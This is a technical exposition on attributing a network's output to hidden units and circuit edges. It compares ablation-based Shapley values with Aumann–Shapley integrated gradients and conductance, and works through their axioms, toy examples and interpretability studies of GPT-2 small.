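# Integrated gradients, conductance and Aumann–Shapley credit for hidden units and circuit edges

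## The problem of dividing credit among hidden units

An artificial neural network computes its output from its input in steps, producing intermediate quantities along the way. There are often many thousands of these, and they are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. The credit problem for hidden units is to determine how much of a given output to attribute to each one. Researchers want to know this to find the parts of a network worth studying, and sometimes to repair the network. In *Neuron Shapley*, for example, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) traced a face-recognition model's biased predictions about Black women to a few internal units and reduced the disparity by switching them off.

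Two procedures for dividing the credit come from the theory of sharing gains and costs. One switches units off in every combination and averages the effects. The other raises all units together from a reference state and adds up each unit's effect along the way. The first is easy to interpret but takes a great deal of computation, whereas the second needs only a modest number of gradient calculations. It is therefore important to know whether the two give the same numbers.

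### A network cut at one layer

Most networks work in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0, z)$. A layer that lies between input and output is a hidden layer. Write $h(x) = (h_1(x), \dots, h_n(x))$ for the numbers in one hidden layer when the input is $x$. The whole network is then

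$$F(x) = G(h(x)),$$

where $G$ stands for everything that happens after that layer. If $x$ is a photograph, $F(x)$ might be the network's score for the label "cat". (If some connection skips the layer, $h$ has to include whatever that connection carries, or the equation fails.)

Each $h_i$ is the activation of one unit. In the simplest networks, a unit is a single neuron. In an image network, it is usually a filter, which applies one pattern detector at every position. In a language model, it may be an attention head, which moves information from earlier words to later ones, or a feature that researchers have extracted from the activations in a separate training step.

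The gradient of $G$ is the list of its slopes, one per unit. The slope $\partial G / \partial h_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $h_i$ changes slightly while the other activations stay fixed. One backward pass computes all $n$ slopes, which is why many credit methods start from gradients.

### Baselines and ablation

Assigning credit also requires a baseline, the reference state against which a method measures a unit's contribution. For a hidden layer, the baseline is a vector $h'$ of reference activations. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, obtained $h'$ by running a reference input through the network. For handwritten digits they used an all-zero image, since zero is the background value. For DNA sequences they used the background frequencies of the four letters.

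Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a baseline value while the rest of the network runs as usual. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three options for that value: zero, the unit's mean activation over a dataset, and its activation on some other input. The third option is called activation patching. Its advocates argue that zeros and means push the model too far from any state it could reach. But the other input used in patching largely determines what the experiment measures. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". If the second prompt swaps in a random name, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random one, not how it produces the right name as such, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*.

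The baseline also determines the strength of the intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the asserted fact, and places every possible replacement value for a unit on one scale. On this scale, the unit's actual activation is $+1$, the midpoint between its activations on the two statements is $0$, and its activation on the opposite statement is $-1$. The positions of zero and mean ablation on the scale vary from prompt to prompt. Two studies that ablate the same unit, one with zeros and the other with means, may therefore report different effects only because their interventions differ in strength, which makes a credit score hard to interpret unless its baseline is known.

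### Why one-at-a-time measures fail

The obvious way to score a unit is to ablate it alone and see how far the output falls. Another is to read off its slope. Both break down on a very small example. Let the layer have two units and let the output be

$$G(h_1, h_2) = \min(h_1 + h_2,\, 1),$$

with both activations at 1 and a baseline of zero. The sum is 2 and the output is 1. Remove the first unit and the output is still 1, and the same goes for the second. Both slopes are zero, since a small change in either activation leaves the sum well above the cap. Yet removing both units costs the entire output. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of this form, with inputs in place of hidden units, to show that ablation and gradients can both miss a signal that has saturated.

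Saturation alone is a problem only for gradients. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give the example of a single unit with activation 2 whose effect on the output is capped at 1. The slope is zero, but ablating the unit correctly lowers the output to 0. Ablation fails too only when there is redundancy, meaning that either of two units can produce the effect alone.

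If the product $h_1 h_2$ replaces the minimum, one-at-a-time ablation gives too much credit instead of too little. Removing either unit now reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two units receive a total credit of 2 for an output of 1. Starting with every unit at baseline and restoring one unit at a time to its actual value reverses the errors, giving too much credit for the minimum and too little for the product.

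| Output, with both units at 1 | Slope in each unit | Loss from removing one unit | Gain from restoring one unit | Change when both units move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1 h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same pattern in terms of logic gates. Removing components one by one finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and restoring them one by one does the reverse. An investigator who does not know which kind of gate is present therefore cannot tell which experiment to trust.

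OR gates occur in trained models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, the primary "name movers", help write the correct name to the output. The model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three heads shrinks that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

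Gong and colleagues also proved that no method using only the same measurements can avoid this problem in general, because a dormant backup and a useless unit can have the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect. For example, suppose the output is $\max(h_1, h_2)$ and three units have activations $1$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so the third has no effect on the output. While the first unit is in place, the second and third are indistinguishable by all three measures. Once the first is removed, ablating the second lowers the output by $\tfrac12$, while ablating the third still changes nothing. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by single ablation separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their ablation effect grew once the primaries were removed scored 0.941.

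Ahmad and colleagues dispute the word "dormant". In their experiments, later components already opposed the main signal in the intact model, and their contribution to the output changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened. Of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 small circuit, seven followed this linear pattern, and all seven opposed the main signal. On their account, removing the name movers reduces existing opposition rather than activating dormant heads. The linear pattern holds only between the activations of the two paired prompts, and three of the ten heads did not fit it, so some components may still be dormant backups. On either account, the effect of ablating a unit depends on which other units are still in place, so a fair credit score has to be based on more than one combination of units.

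### The ablation game and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory has a standard treatment of this. A game, in this sense, is a set of players together with a function $v$ that gives the value each group of players can produce. Here the players are the $n$ units of the layer, and for any set $S$ of units

$$v(S) = G(h_S,\, h'_{\bar S}),$$

the output when the units in $S$ keep their actual activations and all others sit at baseline. This is the ablation game. The value need not be the output on one input. Ghorbani and Zou let $v(S)$ be an image network's accuracy over many pictures, with every filter outside $S$ fixed at its mean output and no retraining. They also let filters from all layers play in one game, since a game confined to one layer leaves out interactions between layers.

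In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the value of any such game. Write $N$ for the full set of units. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when unit $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all $n$ units are put in random order. Unit $i$'s credit is therefore the change in output when it is switched on, averaged over all orders in which the units can be switched on one at a time from the baseline.

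Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows (with $v(\emptyset)$ shifted to zero):

- Efficiency: the credits sum to the total change in output from baseline.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every set of other units receive the same credit.
- Dummy: a unit that never makes a difference receives nothing.
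- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, so are the credits.

Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the total being divided, which the one-at-a-time scores did not do. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* records only three axioms in Shapley's own list, because his version of efficiency already covered players who make no difference.

The proof of uniqueness also gives another way to calculate the value. Consider a game that yields 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ get nothing, by the dummy condition, and the members of $T$ must share the 1 equally, by symmetry and efficiency. All other games are weighted sums of such games, so linearity determines each player's share in them too.

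For $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ there are just two orders to list.

| Order of switching on | Credit to unit 1 | Credit to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, then unit 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2, then unit 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Whichever unit is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. The second method gives the same answer. The game assigns 1 to unit 1, 1 to unit 2, and $-1$ to having both, so each unit's credit is its own 1 plus half of the $-1$, or $\tfrac12$. In the hidden backup example, where the output was $\max(h_1, h_2)$, the credits are $\tfrac34$, $\tfrac14$ and $0$, so the backup no longer gets the same credit as the useless unit.

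Averaging hides how the units interact. The product $h_1 h_2$ also gives $\tfrac12$ to each unit, although it requires both units, while either one is enough under the minimum. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, make the general point that individual contributions cannot reveal redundancy, and that finding it requires examining pairs of units.

### Circuits, edges and the cost of exact credit

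The players need not be units. An edge is the connection by which one component's output enters a later component's input, and an experimenter can ablate it separately, so that one later component receives the baseline value while all the others receive the actual one. A circuit is a set of components and edges that is supposed to account for some behaviour of the model, such as completing the Mary-and-John sentence. To test a circuit $C$, researchers ablate everything outside it and compute its faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues define as

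$$\frac{v(C) - v(\emptyset)}{v(N) - v(\emptyset)},$$

where $v$ measures the model's preference for the right answer and $N$ is now the whole network. Faithfulness is thus one value of an ablation game, rescaled so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Searching for a good circuit usually means scoring the edges first, and a search that patches one edge at a time inherits the trouble with redundant parts.

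Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for nearly all of these games. A layer of $n$ units has $2^n$ possible sets, and each requires at least one run of the network. Twenty units need about a million runs, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit. The usual remedy is to draw orderings of the units at random and average over the sample. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings drawn, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings.

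Sampling has made some large cases possible, but with long computations or less accurate values. Dixit and colleagues scored the 256 expert modules of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each word through only a few of its modules. They sampled 1,000 of the $256!$ possible orders, a number with 507 digits, and the computation took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image network, in two ways. They skipped the part of each order in which too few filters are on for the network to work at all. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged among the top hundred, which gives a reliable list of the most important filters but not an accurate value for every one. On a smaller network, this early stopping reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to under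 10,000 for most filters.

### Raising all units together

We can also move all the units from the baseline to their actual activations together, rather than switching them on one after another. Each unit moves in small steps proportional to the total distance it has to cover. At each step, we multiply the slope of the output with respect to each unit by the amount that unit moved, and add the result to the unit's credit. The changes in output over the steps add up to the total change, so the credits do too. This credit is the Aumann–Shapley value, known in machine learning as integrated gradients. A single backward pass computes the slopes for all units, so the amount of computation depends on the number of steps and hardly at all on the number of units.

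In the example with the minimum, both activations rise together from 0 to 1. Until they reach $\tfrac12$, the output rises with their sum, and each unit gets credit for half of the rise. After that, the output stays at its cap and neither unit gets more credit. Each unit's total is $\tfrac12$, which equals its Shapley value. However, the two units are interchangeable here, so any rule that treats them alike and assigns credits that add up to 1 must give the same split, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

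In general the two procedures use different information about $G$. The possible activations form a box with the baseline at one corner and the actual state at the opposite corner. The ablation game uses the value of $G$ only at the $2^n$ corners. The gradual procedure follows the diagonal through the interior and meets the corners only at the baseline and the actual state. A network could behave differently along the diagonal than at the remaining corners. The question is for which functions $G$, and for which choices of unit and baseline, the two procedures still give every unit the same credit.

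## The Aumann–Shapley value and integrated gradients

### Games with negligible players

The idea of raising all units together comes from economics, where a single buyer or voter often has almost no influence alone. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, and their book followed in 1974. The players are the points of a line segment, a coalition is a set $S$ of them, and $v(S)$ is what the coalition can produce, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. No single point makes a difference by itself, so a value has to assign payoffs to coalitions, where $\varphi(S)$ is the combined payoff of the members of $S$. If two coalitions have no member in common, the payoff of their union must be the sum of their payoffs. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, lists the four conditions that Aumann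 and Shapley placed on $\varphi$. Linearity, efficiency and symmetry carry over from the Shapley value, with symmetry now meaning that relabelling the players relabels the payoffs in the same way. The fourth condition is positivity, which means that if extra players never reduce what a coalition can produce, no coalition receives a negative payoff. Shapley's list for finite games does not include positivity because the other conditions there already imply it.

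Aumann and Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies these conditions for a large class of smooth games with a continuum of players. In the basic games of this class, the output is a continuously differentiable function of a few resources, and no single player holds a noticeable share of any resource. No rule satisfies the conditions for every game with a continuum of players.

The proof begins with games that depend on a single resource. Let $\mu(S)$ be the share of the resource that $S$ holds, and let $v(S) = g(\mu(S))$ with $g(0) = 0$. Exchanging players with equal holdings does not change the game, so by symmetry payoffs must be proportional to holdings. By efficiency they total $g(1)$, so $\varphi(S) = g(1)\,\mu(S)$. Weighted sums of such games come arbitrarily close to every game in the class, so linearity and continuity determine the remaining payoffs.

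### Why a random order follows the diagonal

There is also a formula for this value, and the easiest way to see where it comes from is to return to random orders. Take a large but finite crowd that contains several types of player. Within one type, let player $j$ hold a share $w_j$ of that type's total, so that the shares sum to 1. Now give every player an independent arrival time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. By time $t$ each player has arrived with probability $t$. The share of the type that is present therefore has mean $t$ and variance

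$$t(1-t)\sum_j w_j^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14 \max_j w_j .$$

If even the largest player is tiny, the variance is close to zero. Out of a million equal players, the number present at time $\tfrac12$ typically differs from 500,000 by about 500, or 0.05 per cent of the group. The same is true of every type at once, so a newcomer almost always finds a proportional sample of the population, such as half of every type, and hardly ever finds all of one type and none of another. *Values and Derivatives* describes the result as a player's marginal contribution to a "perfect sample" of the population, averaged over all sample sizes.

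To use this on a network, treat each variable as a crowd. Let $F$ be a function of $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with baseline $x'$ and actual value $x$. Imagine that the change $x_i - x'_i$ consists of a great many small increments, each of them a player of type $i$. When a fraction $t$ of every type has arrived, the state is $x' + t(x - x')$, a point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual value. A newcomer who makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of type $i$ moves $x_i$ by $\varepsilon(x_i - x'_i)$, and so changes the output by about

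$$\varepsilon\,(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i F\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr),$$

where $\partial_i F$ is the slope of $F$ in its $i$-th variable. The arrival time is uniform, so we average this over $t$. The fractions $\varepsilon$ within type $i$ sum to 1, so the whole type receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt .$$

This is the diagonal formula. The variables can be the network's inputs or the activations of one hidden layer. For a hidden layer, $h$ replaces $x$ and $G$ replaces $F$.

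The argument used a large finite crowd, but random orders are hard to define on a true continuum. *A Reformulation of the Aumann-Shapley Random Order Values of Non-Atomic Games* (2022) therefore allows only a restricted family of orders. It shows that the average over these orders exists for most games of bounded variation and that, on a class of smooth games, this average matches the value derived from the axioms.

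Neyman also notes that any continuous value gives two games the same payoffs if they agree on every coalition that is nearly a proportional sample. This explains why the formula ignores $F$ away from the diagonal. That is reasonable for tiny players, since a random order almost always stays near the diagonal, but in an ablation game with two units, the first arrival moves the state straight to a corner of the box. The two kinds of credit differ only in who the players are. The ablation Shapley value has one player per unit, either present or absent, while the Aumann–Shapley value has many tiny players per unit, so a unit can be partly present.

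### Cost sharing and the proportional rule

Two papers of 1982, one by Louis Billera and David Heath and the other by Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman, characterised the value as a way of sharing joint costs. Suppose a plant makes several goods in quantities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ at a joint cost $C(q)$, with $C(0) = 0$. The price of good $i$ is

$$p_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i C(tq)\,dt ,$$

the marginal cost averaged over all scaled-down versions of the same production plan. At these prices revenue exactly covers the cost. Charging the marginal cost at full output does not achieve this. If the cost of $Q$ units is $\sqrt{Q}$, the last unit costs $1/(2\sqrt{Q})$, and selling all $Q$ units at that price recovers only half the cost. Saturated units in a network have the same problem, since their final slope is lower than their average slope.

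*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) summarises the result that Aumann–Shapley is the only cost-sharing method with the following four properties. The shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares for each function. A good that does not affect the cost has a share of zero. Changing units, for example from kilograms to grams, does not change the shares. If the cost depends only on the total quantity of all goods, every good has the same price per unit. This last property, called "average cost for homogeneous goods", accounts for much of the difference from the Shapley value.

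Its consequence for networks is easy to derive. Suppose the output depends on the units only through a weighted sum,

$$F = g(s), \qquad s = \sum_i w_i h_i ,$$

as it does for any single neuron in the next layer. The slope in unit $i$ is $w_i\, g'(s)$, and the factor $g'(s)$ is the same for all units at every point of the path. Write $\Delta h_i = h_i - h'_i$, and let $s'$ be the weighted sum at baseline. Integrating gives

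$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,\Delta h_i \cdot \frac{g(s) - g(s')}{s - s'} .$$

Each unit's credit is proportional to $w_i\,\Delta h_i$, its own contribution to the change in the sum, whatever the shape of $g$. No numerical integration is necessary. (If the contributions cancel, so that $s = s'$, the slope $g'(s)$ takes the place of the ratio.)

For example, suppose three units contribute $2$, $3$ and $-1$ to a sum $s$ that starts at zero, and the output is $g(s) = \max(0, s - 2)$. The sum rises to $4$ and the output rises to $2$, half as much as the sum. Each unit's credit is therefore half its contribution, which gives $1$, $1.5$ and $-0.5$.

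The rule is open to question when units are redundant. Take $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ again, with a baseline of zero but activations of 1 and 3. IG gives the units $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, while the Shapley value is still $\tfrac12$ each, since either unit alone is enough to reach the cap. The proportional split fits a view of activation as identical material that the next layer pools, but equal credit makes more sense if the units are separate parts that either work or fail. Symmetry cannot settle this, because the two units have different activations. The continuum game produces the proportional split only because it counts an activation of 3 as three times as many players as an activation of 1.

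### Integrated gradients and the adding-up property

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) brought the formula to deep learning in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and named it integrated gradients. They wanted to divide a network's prediction among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image, with a black image as the baseline. They argued from axioms because they did not trust the available experiments. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the prediction, the attribution method may be poor, the model may be flawed, or the altered image may be unlike the training data. None of the tests they considered could distinguish between these explanations.

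In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient evaluations at 20 to 300. An example from Sun and Sundararajan shows the effect of averaging. A firm's spending is the product of the amount it buys, the foreign price and the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90.

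| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final slope times change | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

The final slopes assign 130.5 of blame for an increase of 86. Integrated gradients divides the increase exactly.

This adding-up property follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals. Let $\psi(t) = F(x' + t(x - x'))$ be the output at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

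$$\psi'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i F\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \psi(1) - \psi(0) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') .$$

The proof works for any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$, not only the straight line. The rate of change of each variable along the path replaces $x_i - x'_i$, and the attributions have the same sum.

The proof requires the function to have slopes along the path. Functions such as $\max(0, z)$ have kinks, which usually do no harm because the path crosses them at isolated points. But a path can run along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both variables rising from 0 to 1. The slopes do not exist anywhere on this path, so the credits are undefined. Software will usually return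 numbers anyway, and they can depend on how the programmer wrote the function. If the program takes the slope of $\max(0, z)$ at $z = 0$ to be zero, then writing the maximum as $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, and writing it as $\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives it all to $x_1$.

Jumps in the output cause integrated gradients more trouble than kinks do. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) note in *OperatorSHAP* that the method assigns no credit when the output is piecewise constant, for instance when a threshold turns a score into yes or no. The slope is zero wherever it exists, so the credits miss the entire change. Game theorists had the same problem with voting games, where a motion passes once it has a certain share of the votes. That game still has a value, which gives each group of small voters credit in proportion to its votes. *Values and Derivatives* extends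 the diagonal formula to such cases by averaging before differentiating, which the standard integrated-gradients formula does not do.

### Path methods and their axioms

A path method is any rule that integrates slopes along a path from the baseline to the actual value. If $\gamma(t)$ is the path, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, the credit is

$$A^\gamma_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i F(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

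On a monotone path, no variable reverses direction. Different paths can assign credit very differently. For the product $x_1 x_2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1, raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to increase. The opposite order gives all the credit to $x_1$, and the diagonal path gives each variable $\tfrac12$.

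Raising the variables one after another is exactly what happens when units switch on in the ablation game. The Shapley value is therefore an average of $n!$ path methods, one for each order, and each path runs along the edges of the box. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that this average shares the main properties of their method. Three of those properties are Shapley's dummy, linearity and efficiency conditions, applied to functions instead of games; efficiency is the adding-up property under another name. The other two are:

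- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same credits.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two variables never changes the function, and the two have equal baselines and equal actual values, they receive equal credit.

Some popular methods lack implementation invariance. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, works backwards through the layers using ratios of finite changes instead of slopes. The chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general, so the result can depend on how the network breaks a function into steps.

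### What singles out the straight line

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the uniqueness of integrated gradients in two stages, both of which have a gap. They first cited a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to show that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and adding up. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

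Friedman's theorem is about cost sharing, and it assumes that cost functions never decrease and cost shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, and a credit can be negative, so the theorem does not directly apply to networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives a counterexample showing that the 2017 claim fails without these assumptions.

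The product $x_1 x_2$ shows why the sign condition is necessary. Consider a rule that takes twice the credit from the path that raises $x_1$ last and subtracts the credit from the path that raises $x_2$ last. This rule is linear, gives a dummy variable nothing, and assigns credits that add up to the change in output, since its weights sum to $2 - 1 = 1$. But it gives $x_1$ a credit of 2 and $x_2$ a credit of $-1$, even though raising $x_2$ never lowers the output. No average of monotone paths can give such a variable negative credit. In cost sharing, the ban on negative shares excludes this rule.

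This can be repaired by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no variable receive negative credit if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the actual value. It plays the same role as positivity in Aumann and Shapley's definition. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn proved that the methods satisfying linearity, dummy, adding up and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The weights in the average may depend on the baseline and the actual value but not on the function. They proved this for analytic functions, which have no kinks, and extended it to networks with kinks wherever the credits exist and almost none of the paths lie on a kink for any length of time.

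The second gap, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021, is that symmetry preservation applies only when two variables have equal baselines and equal actual values. A path method can follow the straight line in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which means that changing a variable's unit or zero point, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not affect the credits. If all variables change, one can then rescale each of them to run from 0 to 1. In the rescaled problem, symmetry preservation applies to every pair of variables and keeps the path on the diagonal. The original path must be a stretched copy of that diagonal, so it is also straight.

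The Shapley value also satisfies every axiom mentioned so far, including affine scale invariance, and the argument excludes it only by considering single paths and not averages over paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give three further characterisations that do not assume a path, each with a condition that favours the straight line over the Shapley value.

| Conditions that only integrated gradients meets | Why the Shapley value fails |
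|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | It averages over many paths |
| Linearity, adding up, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | It splits $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ equally when the activations are 1 and 3 |
| Linearity, adding up, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | The same example |
| A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | It splits such products equally |

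Proportionality is the homogeneous-goods rule from cost sharing. If the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, each variable's credit is proportional to its size. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that at first glance this rule seems more sensible for dividing money among investors than a prediction among inputs.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if $F$ never rises faster with $x_i$ than $G$ rises with $x_j$, anywhere between the baseline and the actual value, then $x_i$ gets no more credit under $F$ per unit of change in $x_i$ than $x_j$ gets under $G$ per unit of change in $x_j$. For networks with kinks, the theorem requires either non-decreasing positivity as an extra condition or a version of monotonicity that compares small finite steps. In the example with activations 1 and 3, both units have the same slope everywhere, so they must get equal credit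 per unit of activation. The Shapley value violates this by giving $\tfrac12$ per unit of activation to one and $\tfrac16$ to the other.

The last characterisation starts from products of powers and holds for analytic functions. For $x_1^{100}\,x_2$, with both variables going from 0 to 2, integrated gradients divides the output of $2^{101}$ in proportion to the exponents, giving $\tfrac{100}{101}$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{101}$ to $x_2$. The Shapley value gives half to each, because the output is zero if either variable stays at 0. A Taylor series expresses an analytic function as a sum of such products, so a rule for dividing credit in the products, together with continuity, determines the credits for the function.

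The theorems are sound, but they justify using integrated gradients to divide credit among units only if one accepts a few conditions about amounts. A researcher who thinks of units as present or absent has little reason to accept those conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method, and they note that no cost-sharing method can have all the properties people want.

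For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with final values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller variable all along the straight path. The Shapley value gives $\tfrac12$ to each. In their original case for the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

### Whether credits should add up

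All of these characterisations either assume the adding-up property or imply it, but some researchers doubt that credit should have it. *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for using integrated gradients between hidden layers to measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. The post gives the four conditions from the 2017 argument and adds a fifth about coordinates, because a hidden layer has no obviously preferred set of axes. If we rotate the layer's axes so that the activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit.

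As stated, the fifth condition does not exclude the Shapley value. After the rotation, only one coordinate differs from a baseline of zero, so ablating any of the others changes nothing and the Shapley value also gives them no credit. The proof sketched in the post relies on the stronger assumption that the method follows the same curve through activation space whichever axes we use. A curve that is monotone for every choice of axes must be straight. This is a good reason to prefer integrated gradients for a layer without natural axes. It is a weaker reason for neurons that each apply $\max(0, z)$ to their own input, because that operation makes the neuron axes different from rotated ones.

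A commenter under the post was tentatively sceptical, seeing no reason to care about the slope of the output at the baseline, whether that is zero or the mean activation. The commenter also rejected the requirement that attributions add up, arguing that no sensible method can meet it, and extended this view to attribution in general. Someone replied by asking whether that meant also rejecting Shapley values in ordinary games, which add up too. They tentatively defended the property as a form of normalisation, because unbounded numbers hardly seem to be attributions.

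The complaint about slopes near the baseline is a complaint about the choice of baseline. If we ignore the first tenth of the path, the remaining credits are exactly the integrated gradients from a new baseline one tenth of the way along, and they add up to the change from that point. A sceptic can therefore drop that stretch and keep the method, but needs a reason to stop at one tenth. Apollo Research offers no principled choice of baseline either. Using mean activations as the baseline causes a further problem across layers, because feeding one layer's means forward does not generally produce the next layer's means. Credits measured from one layer's means then fail to sum to the next layer's activations measured from its own means.

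The reply's claim about normalisation is too strong. Requiring credits to add up to a given total does not limit the size of any single credit. If the output is $h_1 - h_2$ and the activations rise from zero to 100 and 99, the credits are $100$ and $-99$ for an output of 1. The property is useful when there is a definite total to divide, as when a firm sets bonuses according to each department's part in a change in spending. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it mattered most when people use the model's score as a number, as with an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. It does not help a researcher who wants to know what will happen if one unit is removed. For $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ with both activations at 1, removing either unit alone changes the output by zero, so the two effects do not add up to the output of 1.

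Another comment in the same discussion asked whether integrated gradients is simply slower than ablation. It is for a single interaction, since ablation needs one forward pass and the integral needs a forward and a backward pass at every step. But integrated gradients can be faster for measuring how every connection between two layers of $d$ features each affects the model's final loss. Ablating the connections separately takes $d^2$ forward passes, whereas integrated gradients takes about $d$ times the number of steps. With 1,000 features per layer and 20 steps, ablation takes a million passes and integrated gradients takes about 20,000.

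Apollo Research also gives up the adding-up property when it combines credits across a dataset. To find connections that matter over the whole dataset, the post takes the root mean square of the credits from single inputs, so that credits of 3 on one input and $-3$ on another don't cancel. The project only needed the combined scores to tell strong interactions from weak ones, and the post reports that they do this well enough in practice.

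## Three ways to apply path integrals to a hidden unit

There are two natural paths for a path integral over a hidden layer. We can move the network's input in a straight line and let the hidden activations follow, or we can set the activations directly and move them in a straight line. Both paths start at the baseline activations $h' = h(x')$ and end at the same point, but they differ unless the layer responds linearly to the input. Researchers have used both paths, and also a third method that mixes them.

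### Splitting input credit with the chain rule

Dhamdhere and colleagues began with the integrated gradients of the inputs and worked out how much of that credit passes through each hidden unit. Write $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$ for the input at a fraction $t$ of the way along. By the chain rule, the output's slope in input $i$ is a sum over the units of the layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

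If we put this sum into the formula for integrated gradients and keep only the term for unit $j$, we get the conductance of unit $j$ for input $i$:

$$C_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,dt .$$

These numbers form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Row $i$ sums to $\mathrm{IG}_i$ by the chain rule, and column $j$ sums to the unit's total conductance $C_j$. The whole table sums to $F(x) - F(x')$, so conductance has the adding-up property.

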